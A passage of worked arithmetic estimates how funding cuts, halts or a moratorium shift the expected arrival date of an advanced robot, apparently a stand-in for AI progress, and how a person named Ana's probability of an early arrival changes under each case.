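In this example, a lasting change in funding moves the date much further than a two-year halt does. Halving the budget adds 6.2 years, while a complete halt adds only two. If a partial halt also led investors to withdraw half of the funding permanently, the wait would grow from 20 years to 26.9, and the lost funding would cause about nine-tenths of the delay. If governments instead doubled the funding, the robot would arrive earlier, despite the partial halt, than it would have with no halt and no extra money.

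To match her expected date of 2036, Ana has to halve F and W. The partial halt would still cause a delay of about nine months, because the delay depends on the length of the halt and not on how much work remains. If she spreads her 22.5% chance of a pass before 2033 evenly over the roughly six years left, a halt that began now would lower it to about 20%. A moratorium could lower it to 5%, as she earlier supposed, only if it covered nearly everyone and lasted for most of those six years.
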